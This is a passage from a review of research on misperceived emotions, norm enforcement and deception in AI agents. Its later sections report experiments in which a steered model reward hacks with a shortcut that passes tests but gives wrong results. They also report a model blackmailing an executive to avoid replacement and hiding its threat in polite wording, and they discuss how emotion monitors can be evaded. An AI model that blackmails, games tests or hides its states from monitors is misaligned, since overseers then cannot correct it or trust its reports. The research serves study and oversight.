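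Anagnou and colleagues explain that restraint no longer protected an agent from punishment, so it might as well eat as much as it could. For example, suppose a watcher tolerates a bite of 0.5 on average, with a typical error of 0.2. It would punish an agent for about 31% of bites of 0.4 and about 69% of bites of 0.6. Without the error, these figures would be 0% and 100%.

Noise harmed the population, but evolution did not remove it. In longer runs, most populations that grew large had started with little noise in how much agents ate and tolerated, rather than losing it over time. Noise in how harshly agents punished even increased. Anagnou and colleagues suggest that an agent gains little by becoming more consistent while others remain erratic, and that erratic behaviour may help an agent avoid punishment. Removing the noise might require competition between groups, which their simulation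 doesn't include.

They write that the noise can represent errors in either behaviour or perception. The error in the tolerance threshold is the closest to misperception, because raising a threshold by 0.1 has the same effect as underestimating a bite by 0.1. But this is a misreading of an act, like Nest agents mistaking a healthy customer for an ill one. The agents show no emotions and can't misread a punishment, since it only takes away their energy. They don't learn from punishment either, because their standards change only through births and deaths.

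Anagnou and colleagues added noise to all three traits at once, and they acknowledge that they would have to add it to one at a time to find out which caused the damage. The simulation does show that a norm can fail when punishment depends too little on behaviour. Agents that retaliate for emotions they have misread could cause the same failure. If Alice squints at the sun and Bob mistakes this for a scowl and scowls back, she may scowl at him in return. Anagnou and colleagues cite work by Bendor and others in which generous strategies did well in a noisy prisoner's dilemma because they avoided such cycles of retaliation.

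People also do worse when punishment is noisy. *The cost of noise* (2021) reports experiments in which players contributed less and punished more as the noise increased, and sometimes punished those who had cooperated. They gained 45% less than in a version without noise.

### When it helps to overestimate punishment

Errors in what agents believe about punishment can have the opposite effect. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group of 20 agents that can contribute to a shared resource, contribute and monitor others, or do neither. Monitors punish free riders, but the group starts without any monitors, so agents have little reason to contribute. The group needs a critical mass of participants before its rules benefit anyone.

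In the model, an agent gives up 1 point by contributing, and the expected punishment for free riding is a quarter of a point per monitor. So contributing becomes the better choice at about four monitors. If agents overestimate the punishment by half, three monitors are enough. If they underestimate it by a quarter, the group needs six.

Anagnou and colleagues also find that unbiased noise lowers the number of cooperators needed, even though agents overestimate punishment as much as they underestimate it. They attribute this to an asymmetry near zero, where an agent can underestimate a very small expected punishment only slightly but can overestimate it several times over. Agents that overestimate it may start contributing or monitoring, and more monitors make the punishment real. Random errors that average out across estimates can therefore still affect what a group does, because a few agents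 that overreact can change the situation for everybody else.

This suggests that a new queue may benefit if Bob mistakes some neutral faces for disapproving ones after he pushes in. Making the same mistake after he waits would narrow the gap between the disapproval he sees in the two cases.

### Outrage that looks stronger than it was

On social media, readers overestimate anger but not happiness. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to find tweets about American politics that expressed high or low outrage. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, they asked its author how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it. Other partisan Americans then read the tweets and estimated the authors' feelings on the same seven-point scale.

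| Study | Authors | Readers | Outrage: readers' estimate minus authors' report | Happiness: readers' estimate minus authors' report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 110 | +0.59 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 200 | 190 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| 3 | same tweets as study 2 | 350 | +0.62 | −0.06 |

The differences in happiness are small enough to be due to chance. The more readers used social media to follow politics, the more they tended to overestimate outrage, though only weakly (a correlation of about 0.2).

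In a fourth study, 600 participants each saw one of two artificial newsfeeds. The people who wrote the tweets in both feeds had reported equal outrage, but one feed contained the tweets whose outrage earlier readers had overestimated most. Participants who saw this feed rated the whole network's outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for the other feed. Much of this difference follows from the design, because Brady and colleagues chose tweets that looked angrier. But 5.82 is also higher than 5.30, the average outrage rating earlier readers gave the same tweets one at a time. People seem to give the angriest messages extra weight when they judge a group, which makes their overestimate larger.

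A fifth study used the same two feeds to ask 1,200 people about the network's norms. Those who saw the feed with overestimated outrage rated new outraged tweets as 0.43 standard deviations more appropriate to post there. They also thought the network's members felt less warmth towards their political opponents, rating it 16 rather than 48 on a warmth scale.

The data for the first three studies contained duplicated observations. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, corrected the error and still reproduced all the reported effects.

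The mismatch could have arisen because writers sounded angrier in their tweets than they felt, or because readers misread honest tweets. In a news article that Nordot republished, Brady said that exaggeration by writers didn't seem to explain the whole effect, but that the study wasn't designed to separate the two causes. The writers' survey answers were also displays of emotion, and some writers may have played down their anger to a researcher.

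The norm that readers misjudged here is about how much outrage members should express. Brady and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who think their network is angrier than it is may express more outrage than they feel, or that moderates may keep quiet. If they are right, misreading can lead to faking, and later readers will see a network that does display the outrage earlier readers imagined.

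### Learning a norm from unreliable evidence

An agent that expects errors can still learn a norm from imperfect evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer norms from what others do, without any sanctions. The agents pick apples and clean a polluted river. A newcomer considers 68 possible norms, such as a ban on picking apples where few are left, and updates its belief in each after every action it sees:

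P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm).

The newcomer expects others to follow a norm most of the time, and it treats disadvantageous or forbidden actions as unlikely rather than impossible. One violation therefore lowers its confidence in the norm without ruling the norm out.

In the queue example, suppose Bob initially thinks the norm is as likely to exist as not. He expects customers to wait 90% of the time if it exists and 40% if it doesn't. Each customer who waits multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each one who pushes in divides them by 6. After eight customers have waited and one has pushed in, Bob is 99% sure that the norm exists. If he had assumed that nobody ever breaks a norm, the one queue-jumper would have convinced him that there was none.

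In the simulation, newcomers learned most of the norms within 300 steps, compared with millions for methods that learn by trial and error. They were worse at learning a norm that required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers often couldn't catch up with a cleaner to pay them, so newcomers saw few payments and tended to conclude that farmers owed nothing.

Newcomers also learned norms that didn't exist. When there were five real norms, they had identified 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms they believed in were real. Some of the others were variants of real ones. One newcomer concluded that moving around was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because it never saw anyone do so, but the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

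### What a Bayesian reader of faces can't correct

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents observe actions perfectly and don't display emotions, but the same method works with emotional displays if Bob allows for his own errors in reading them. Suppose he believes that he misreads 10% of friendly faces as angry and 20% of angry faces as friendly. When he pushes in, he is eight times as likely to see a scowl if the norm exists as if it doesn't, and 4.5 times as likely to see a smile if it doesn't exist as if it does. If he starts from even odds, three scowls and one smile make him 99% sure that the norm exists.

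Now suppose that nobody minds queue-jumping, but he misreads half of all friendly faces as angry. After 20 reactions, he will think he has seen about ten scowls and ten smiles. Because he still believes that he rarely misreads friendly faces, he concludes that there is a 99.7% probability that the norm exists. He has a fair margin for error, since more reactions will convince him of a norm that doesn't exist only if his real error rate is above about 42%.

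### How a mistaken belief becomes shared

Each of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents assumes that the others already know the norms. This makes learning much faster, because an agent doesn't have to work out what the others believe. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the assumption can be false. It was false in one experiment, where three agents started without any established norms. Each tried out norms it considered possible, the others took its behaviour as evidence, and eventually they agreed on a set of norms, many of which had no useful function.

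A misread emotion could start the same process. Suppose Bob puts his basket on the ground, sees Alice squint at the sun, and thinks he has annoyed her. From then on, he holds his basket. The next customer notices and does the same, and so does the one after. Soon everybody holds their basket and believes that the others would mind if they didn't, although nobody ever minded.

This resembles false enforcement, but it can happen without pressure or pretence. If a researcher privately asked the customers whether the norm existed, they would all sincerely say yes. The researcher would discover the mistake only by asking each customer whether they personally minded baskets on the ground.

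### How alarm spreads through a crowd

People in a crowd react to each other's reactions, so one person's reading of an emotion can affect others who never saw the original event. Durupinar (2026) simulated this with language-model agents in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*. About every three seconds, a program describes to each agent its neighbours' faces, gestures, voices and movements. The language model uses this description and the agent's personality, memory and mood to update the agent's emotional state and choose its next display. The simulation has no rule that copies an emotion from one agent to another.

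In one scenario, 26 agents stood along a narrow lane, with a panicked group of four at one end. Alarm travelled down the lane at about one metre per second. Within 12 metres of the group, 97% of agents panicked at some point, compared with 15% at the far end. Agents outside the original group were panicked 60% of the time on average, but 9% of the time when they couldn't perceive each other's displays.

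| Displays that agents could perceive | Share of time panicked (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 60 |
| Voices only | 48 |
| Gestures only | 31 |
| Movement only | 17 |
| Faces only | 16 |
| None | 9 |

Voices had the largest effect because they reached the most agents. Gestures spread more alarm than faces partly because agents interpreted them differently. In the recorded reasoning, agents took a fearful face as a sign of how that person felt, but a shielding gesture as a sign of danger nearby.

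When alarm spreads like this, counting reactions can mislead an observer. If Bob sees ten frightened people who all reacted to the same mistaken person, he has little more evidence than if he had seen one. Averaging ten independent readings reduces the typical error by 68% compared with a single reading, but by only 26% if the errors of any two readings have a correlation of 0.5. Alarm can also outlast its cause. In an evacuation scenario, the share of alarmed agents peaked at 47% and settled at 22% on average after they reached a safe area, though this varied widely between runs. Durupinar notes that agents that had calmed down could become alarmed again when they saw others panicking.

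The program always names a display correctly, but neighbours still respond to it in different ways. When Durupinar added four angry provocateurs to a crowd at a narrow gate, anger rose from 31% to 54% of a disagreeable crowd's displays. In an average crowd, anger rose only from 8% to 14%, while fear rose from 30% to 45%. If the provocateurs were angry about queue-jumping, the disagreeable crowd might join in the scolding, while the average crowd might stay away from the gate.

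The frightened agents may have read the anger correctly, since fear can be a sensible response to an angry person. The study records what agents felt in response to a display, not which emotion they thought the display expressed. Durupinar found a likelier case of misreading in a separate test, where highly neurotic agents saw a joyful crowd and described its energy as faintly threatening.

Some agents also hid their emotions. When Durupinar told emotionally stable agents that they were panicked but described a harmless scene, the agents kept a neutral face in all 40 trials. Even perceptive neighbours cannot tell from a neutral face that such an agent is panicked.

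The results depend heavily on the language model. Most of the experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. When Durupinar repeated the lane scenario with GPT-4o-mini, no agent outside the original group panicked in any of 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini could recognise alarm in separate tests, but the original group showed it only 3% of the time, compared with 98% with Gemini. The other agents therefore had almost nothing to react to. In a simulation of norm enforcement, a researcher could easily mistake this lack of expression for indifference to the norm.

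## Do language models show the emotional states that drive their behaviour?

A language-model agent that writes calmly may have no internal state resembling alarm or anger, or it may have one that affects its decisions but doesn't show in its text. Either could be true of Durupinar's GPT-4o-mini agents, which hardly ever displayed alarm. Researchers have begun to examine the internals of models to distinguish these possibilities. However, a mismatch between state and text isn't necessarily dishonest, and computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what would make it dishonest.

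### When a display is deceptive

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a formal definition that Ward and others had developed for AI systems. It defines belief and intention through behaviour, so it can apply to a program without assuming that the program has a mind. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if three conditions hold:

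- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the statement, and the statement is false.
- S doesn't believe the statement.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement is false. An agent intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about. The test is whether it would be content to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did.

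In Sahbane and colleagues' first example, a signaller is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points if it avoids an attack, and another point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. A weak signaller that honestly retreats provokes an attack and earns 1 point. If it defends, the opponent takes it for strong and doesn't attack, so it earns 2. If the opponent never attacked, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3, so it defends only to influence the opponent.

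If Alice is calm but scowls to keep Bob out of the queue, she meets the same definition, as long as she wouldn't scowl if he were going to wait anyway.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, gives a broader definition. A robot deceives if it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally have of such signals, and if this serves some ulterior end. The end can belong to the robot or to somebody else, such as its manufacturer. Danaher then divides deception by what the signal is about:

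- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about their health.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or internal state that it has, as when a robot looks away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

Under this scheme, faked anger is superficial state deception and masked anger is hidden state deception. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver. They argue that deception does not require intention, because a robot can create false beliefs without anyone meaning it to.

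A Noe agent isn't deceptive by any of these standards, because it can't choose its display and the display always matches its emotion.

The buyer that Luca and colleagues told to act angry probably fails the test for intention. Its prompt would presumably make it act angry even if the seller's price were fixed. The person who wrote the prompt might pass the test. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano secretly writes another man's love letters.

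A chatbot that says it is happy to help makes a claim about its own state. Sherry Turkle, a critic of emotional machines, argues that simulated feeling is never feeling. If she is right, the phrase is a superficial state deception, because it signals a feeling the chatbot lacks. Danaher replies that nobody has direct access to another's inner states, so behaviour is the best evidence of them. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares, people are justified in believing that it does. Its expression of care is deceptive only if its other behaviour contradicts it. Danaher calls this ethical behaviourism and presents it as a claim about evidence, not about what emotions are.

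The formal definition can't answer this question by itself, because it applies only to statements that are true or false. "This chatbot is happy" is neither until somebody specifies what inside a language model would make it true.

### How researchers located emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for something measurable that might be an emotional state driving behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through many layers. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to an emotion concept.

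The researchers found these vectors as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's fence or a cancelled party, about a character with that emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
3. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations, starting at the 50th token of each story.
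4. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average for all emotions.
5. They removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

Before the last correction, each vector is therefore

vector(emotion) = average activation(stories with that emotion) − average activation(all emotions).

The researchers measured an emotion in new text by calculating how far the model's activation pointed in the direction of that emotion's vector. They tested the vector's effect by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it runs.

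The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great because a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has ended their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active, particularly just before the model's reply. The user sounded cheerful in both versions, so the vector's activity reflected the danger of the situation.

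The vectors are also related to the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to pick between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from creative writing to defrauding elderly people. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71). The correlation for "hostile" was −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector and the model's preferences closely predicted the effect of steering (a correlation of 0.85).

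The vectors change what the agent prefers, as do the nearby emotions that a Noe agent amplifies into its scores. This makes the vectors better candidates for a felt emotion than the stored "current emotion" in EmoMAS, which only recorded the last display.

### Effects on cheating and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model in situations where it might misbehave. In one set of seven programming tasks, no legitimate program could pass all the tests. The model could report the problem or reward hack, which here means passing the tests without doing what the task is meant to achieve. Raising the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1, measured as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations, increased reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The same change in "calm" reduced it from about 65% to about 10%.

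In another scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that the company will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The table compares the results with those for one programming task that asks for a function to sum a list of numbers.

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Cheating when summing a list (%) | Blackmailing Kyle (%) |
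|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 22 |
| Towards "desperate" | 100 | 72 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 100 | 66 |

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail rarer, so whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't explain these effects. Steering weakly towards anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and could no longer use it to threaten Kyle. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts.

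The blackmail rates come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone, so the experiment can't measure how often a model in ordinary use would. It does show that an internal emotion concept can change a serious decision, at least when researchers adjust the concept by hand.

Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model suggested testing the claim with a dated and witnessed painting, but the model steered towards "loving" called the paintings a gift. Steering away from these three emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. If such an agent approved of Bob's conduct in a queue, its warmth might match its internal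 state and still be weak evidence that he had kept the norm.

### Cheating in a calm voice

The list-summing task provides the clearest evidence that an emotion can drive a model's behaviour without showing in its text. One test requires the program to sum 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function, the fastest legitimate option, takes about five times as long.

In an unsteered run, the model tried several alternatives, kept the built-in function and explained that the time limit was probably too strict. In a run steered towards "desperate", it found that most of the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, which a formula can sum almost instantly. It wrote a program that checks up to ten numbers and then applies the formula to the whole list. The program passes the tests, but it returns a wrong total without warning if the eleventh number breaks the pattern.

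Sofroniew and colleagues report that this transcript contains no clearly visible signs of desperation or any other emotion. The model analysed the tests and called its shortcut a key insight. When the researchers steered it away from "calm" instead, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. Both kinds of steering made the model cheat in every run of this task, but a supervisor judging it by its tone would have become suspicious only when reading the second transcript.

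Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, limits the claim to "some cases". The researchers found that stronger steering generally produced more visible emotion. They added the "desperate" vector artificially, so the result shows that the gap can occur, but not how often.

In one run of the same task without steering, the "desperate" vector also became more active after each failed attempt, peaked around the decision to cheat, and fell once the tests passed. The text showed some sign of this, since the model complained that the time limit seemed unreasonable.

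An unsteered blackmail transcript shows another kind of gap, between the model's private reasoning and what it wrote to others. In its reasoning, the model noted that the company would restrict its access in seven minutes, while the "desperate" vector was highly active. The email it then sent to Kyle was polite and avoided an explicit threat. Kyle could not see the reasoning, where the urgency was visible.

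Whether the model's calm tone while cheating counts as deception depends on the definition. Ward's definition requires that the model wrote calmly in order to influence somebody's decision, and there is no evidence of that. Danaher's hidden state deception requires an ulterior purpose, and the model may simply write about code in a composed tone. Sharkey and Sharkey would care more that the tone could give a reader a false belief. The email to Kyle is closer to deception under the definitions that require intent, because the model worded it to influence him. But the wording mainly disguised a threat, and the model may not have been trying to hide desperation.

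Danaher could also point out that cheating is behaviour, so a careful observer who read the code would notice that the calm explanation didn't fit it. But the code would show only the shortcut. The researchers had to measure and change the model's internal activity to learn that desperation had made the shortcut more likely.

### Emotions that a situation implies but nobody shows

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find hidden emotions more directly. They generated dialogues in which a speaker has one emotion and displays another. In one, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate, but tells a co-worker that this colleague will do well. They used 15 emotions, which gave 210 pairs of different hidden and displayed emotions, and generated 100 dialogues for each pair. They then extracted a vector for each hidden emotion.

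The vectors mostly became active when a situation implied an emotion that the speaker didn't express, for example when somebody who might well be angry said "I am not angry". The researchers therefore call them emotion deflection vectors. They had hoped the vectors would indicate what a speaker feels, whether or not it shows.

Steering shows how deflection vectors differ from ordinary emotion vectors. The researchers wrote that David was desperate because his marriage was falling apart, and had a friend ask how to help. Without steering, the model had David say he was confused and didn't know what to do. When the researchers increased the desperation deflection vector, David denied being desperate and said he was just a little down. Reducing an ordinary emotion vector instead tended to remove the emotion from the answer, and usually made the character sound more positive.

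When users insulted the model, it answered calmly, and the "anger deflection" vector was active while the ordinary "angry" vector was not. When users described an injustice done to someone else, the model expressed disapproval and the deflection vector was inactive. It was active again while the model drafted the blackmail email in measured language.

Steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail. Hidden anger would be expected to change the model's behaviour, so this result is evidence against the idea that the model was hiding its anger at the insults and at Kyle. The vectors could instead represent the fact that anger would be a natural reaction here and that the text doesn't express it. They also became active after some very positive messages, such as users thanking the model, and the researchers can't explain why.

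### Whose emotion does a vector represent?

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became highly active when the model read an email in which another character, Kyle, begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. At that point the vector reflected Kyle's desperation. Later, while the model planned its threat, it reflected Alex's situation. The vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, and the model uses them for users, fictional characters and itself.

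Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mainly follow the current or upcoming phrase rather than persisting as a mood does. A person who has had terrible news, by contrast, usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Vector activity at the colon after the assistant's name, which the model processes just before it replies, predicted the emotional content of the reply well (a correlation of 0.87), and better than activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

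This suggests that the vectors partly measure the emotion the model is about to express. A match between vector and text is then weak evidence of honesty, because preparing a cheerful sentence could produce both. For example, the "happy" vector was active when the model responded to a request for running advice with "Great question!" The chatbot that says it is happy to help may therefore have a matching internal state, but possibly only because it is preparing to sound happy.

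The researchers also searched for a persistent signal. They trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion from the model's activations, using conversations in which the character showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| What the character was doing | Classifier correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Expressing the emotion | 71 |
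| Hiding it | 76 |
| Discussing a neutral topic | 39 |
| Writing a story | 76 |
| Talking about other people | 83 |

The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues, because on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little recognisable emotion. These figures may therefore overstate how easy hidden emotions are to detect compared with displayed ones. A persistent state may still exist in a form that their methods can't detect. Alternatively, the model might work out the emotion again whenever it needs it, using its attention mechanism to retrieve information from earlier text.

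In Sonnet 4.5, "felt emotion" could therefore mean the activity just before a reply, the average during the reply, or whatever the model can retrieve from earlier in the conversation. These measures may disagree, so researchers would have to choose one before judging whether a display matched it. None would show that the model experiences anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that arise from internal emotion concepts. They make no claim about experience.

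### Emotion circuits in open models

The evidence about Sonnet 4.5 comes from its developer, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements because they don't have access to the model's parameters. Studies of open models provide a partial check.

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced the components that produce emotional text in LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model, and reproduced their framework on another, Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events, using no emotion words, and told the model to respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each event, they subtracted the average activation across the six responses from the activation for each response, to isolate the differences between emotions.

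They then switched off the components that contributed most to each emotion. Removing two to four neurons per layer sharply weakened the internal signal for the emotion, but removing up to 128 made little further difference. A few attention heads, the units that retrieve information from earlier tokens, had a similarly large influence. Wang and colleagues combined these components across layers into what they call emotion circuits, and compared three ways of producing a chosen emotion on new events:

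| Method | Replies that expressed the intended emotion (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96 |
| Steering with an emotion vector | 91.22 |
| Adjusting the circuit | 99.65 |

These results support the finding that emotion concepts have identifiable internal causes in language models. But Wang and colleagues identified the components from replies in which the model expressed an emotion on request, and they measured success by how the text sounded. Their circuits therefore explain how a model displays emotion, but not the other effects of emotion concepts studied in the cheating and blackmail experiments.

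The circuits also give designers another way to fake emotions. If a designer adjusts a negotiating model's anger circuit, an auditor who reads the prompt will find no instruction to be angry, and would have to check whether anyone had altered the model's internal activity.

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) compared what models' activations contain with what the models write. They used about 400,000 short texts, some from Reddit and others rewritten or invented by a model. They either asked a model to name the emotion in a text or trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the model's last layer.

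| Model | Correct when asked (%) | Correct using the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 58.1 | 74.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 76.8 | 77.2 |

Small models had more information about the emotion than they could put into an answer. This doesn't show that they were concealing it, because the probe was trained on labelled examples while the models had to answer without any, and the gap nearly disappeared in larger models. Another language model produced the labels, so they aren't an independent record of what any writer felt.

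Zhang and Zhong also report that the emotional tone at the start of a text remains detectable for hundreds of tokens, which seems to contradict the short-lived vectors in Sonnet 4.5. The findings may be compatible, because a probe can detect a trace of earlier text that isn't anyone's current mood, just as a reader on page three can still tell that page one was sad. The models and methods also differ, so persistence might vary between them.

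### How training could teach concealment

A developer who sees a model express desperation might train it to stop. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that this could leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to conceal it. A reward for calm wording can't distinguish a model that has become calmer inside from one that has changed only its words. Changing only the words may not be difficult, since the deflection vectors suggest that models already represent people who deny an emotion.

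The researchers add that a model that learned to mask desperation might become more secretive or dishonest about other things. They compare this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. In its summary, Anthropic says that systems that visibly express states such as desperation serve people better than ones that learn to hide them.

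This warning is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The closest evidence comes from the ordinary training that turned the base model into Claude, which increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and reduced that of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The text changed in a similar direction. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the trained one replied that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. In this case, the training seems to have changed both the internal state and its display, with no sign that it taught the model to hide its internal state.

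Sofroniew and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Soligo and others, who studied expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed further training to reduce them. Researchers could test whether such training conceals distress or reduces it by measuring the relevant vectors in the same difficult situations before and after training. If the text became calmer while the vectors stayed active and steering with them still changed decisions, the warning about concealment would have much stronger support.

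Another approach is to train against deception instead of against emotional language. Sahbane and colleagues compared two methods in simple games. With path-specific objectives, the agent learns as though its signals couldn't influence the other agent's decision, so it has no reason to send a false one. This worked in the game with the weak signaller. In a second game, where the agent could earn points only by influencing its partner's guess, it learned nothing. An agent that enforces norms has the same problem, because a scowl at a queue-jumper is meant to influence him.

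The other method, shielding, checks each new policy for deception in every possible situation and keeps the old policy if the new one fails. It produced the best honest policy in both games. But each game has at most six situations, and the checker has access to the truth in all of them. Shielding an emotional display would require knowing the agent's emotion, which would mean deciding what to measure inside the agent and measuring it.

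### Agents that see only each other's text

In a group of language-model agents, each usually sees the others' messages but not their activations or private reasoning. Suppose Bob jumps a queue and Alice replies politely, even though an internal representation of anger makes her less likely to help him later. Bob would see no disapproval in her reply and learn nothing from it about the norm. When she later refused to help, he might not connect the refusal with the queue. Her anger would still affect him, but it would no longer warn him against pushing in.

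A researcher who reads only the messages would miss her anger too. The researcher could also infer anger wrongly, since an agent can write an angry complaint because its role calls for one, without anything like anger influencing its choices.

Measurements inside the agents could also help with the accurate-perception assumption. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 has separate vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and for that of the other party. When they steered it with the vector for "the other speaker is angry", it apologised to a user who had only said hello. Of the 171 vectors for the current speaker's emotion, the most similar to this "angry" vector were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". This resembles the rule in Noe by which other agents' negative emotions trigger shame or guilt, but Sonnet 4.5 learned the association from data.

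An experimenter with access to two such agents could therefore record the sender's own emotion vectors, the emotion expressed in its message, and the receiver's vectors for the other speaker when one replies to the other. Comparing the first two would test whether the sender shows its emotions honestly, and comparing the last two would test whether the receiver perceives the expressed emotion accurately. The researchers caution that they derived these vectors from artificial dialogues, and that the receiver's vector seems to mix the other speaker's emotion with a likely reaction to it. The receiver's vector would therefore measure perceived emotion only roughly.

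Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion vectors to monitor models in use, so that high levels of desperation or anger trigger extra checks. The usefulness of this depends partly on how often models misbehave. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its sessions, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those and 10% of the others. In 10,000 sessions, the alarm would go off correctly 80 times and falsely 990 times, so only about 7% of alarms would indicate cheating. That may still be worthwhile if the extra check takes little time or computation, but an alarm alone wouldn't justify concluding that the model cheated. Some alarms would come from models that were only reading or writing about desperate people.

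Low readings on an emotion monitor don't prove that a model is calm. The emotion may take a form that the vectors miss, or another process may drive the behaviour. For instance, reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, so a monitor that measured only high levels of negative emotions could miss that case. If developers trained a model to keep its readings low, it might also learn to represent the same state in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

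Measuring a model's internal states is most useful when researchers also intervene on them. If activation of the "desperate" vector rises before an agent cheats, and the agent cheats less when researchers reduce that activation, they have good evidence that the state contributes to the cheating, whatever the agent writes about itself. They can then check whether the agent's messages gave other agents any sign of the state. Measuring and changing these states requires access to the model's activations. Users of commercial chatbots don't have that access, and neither does an agent negotiating with another company's agent.
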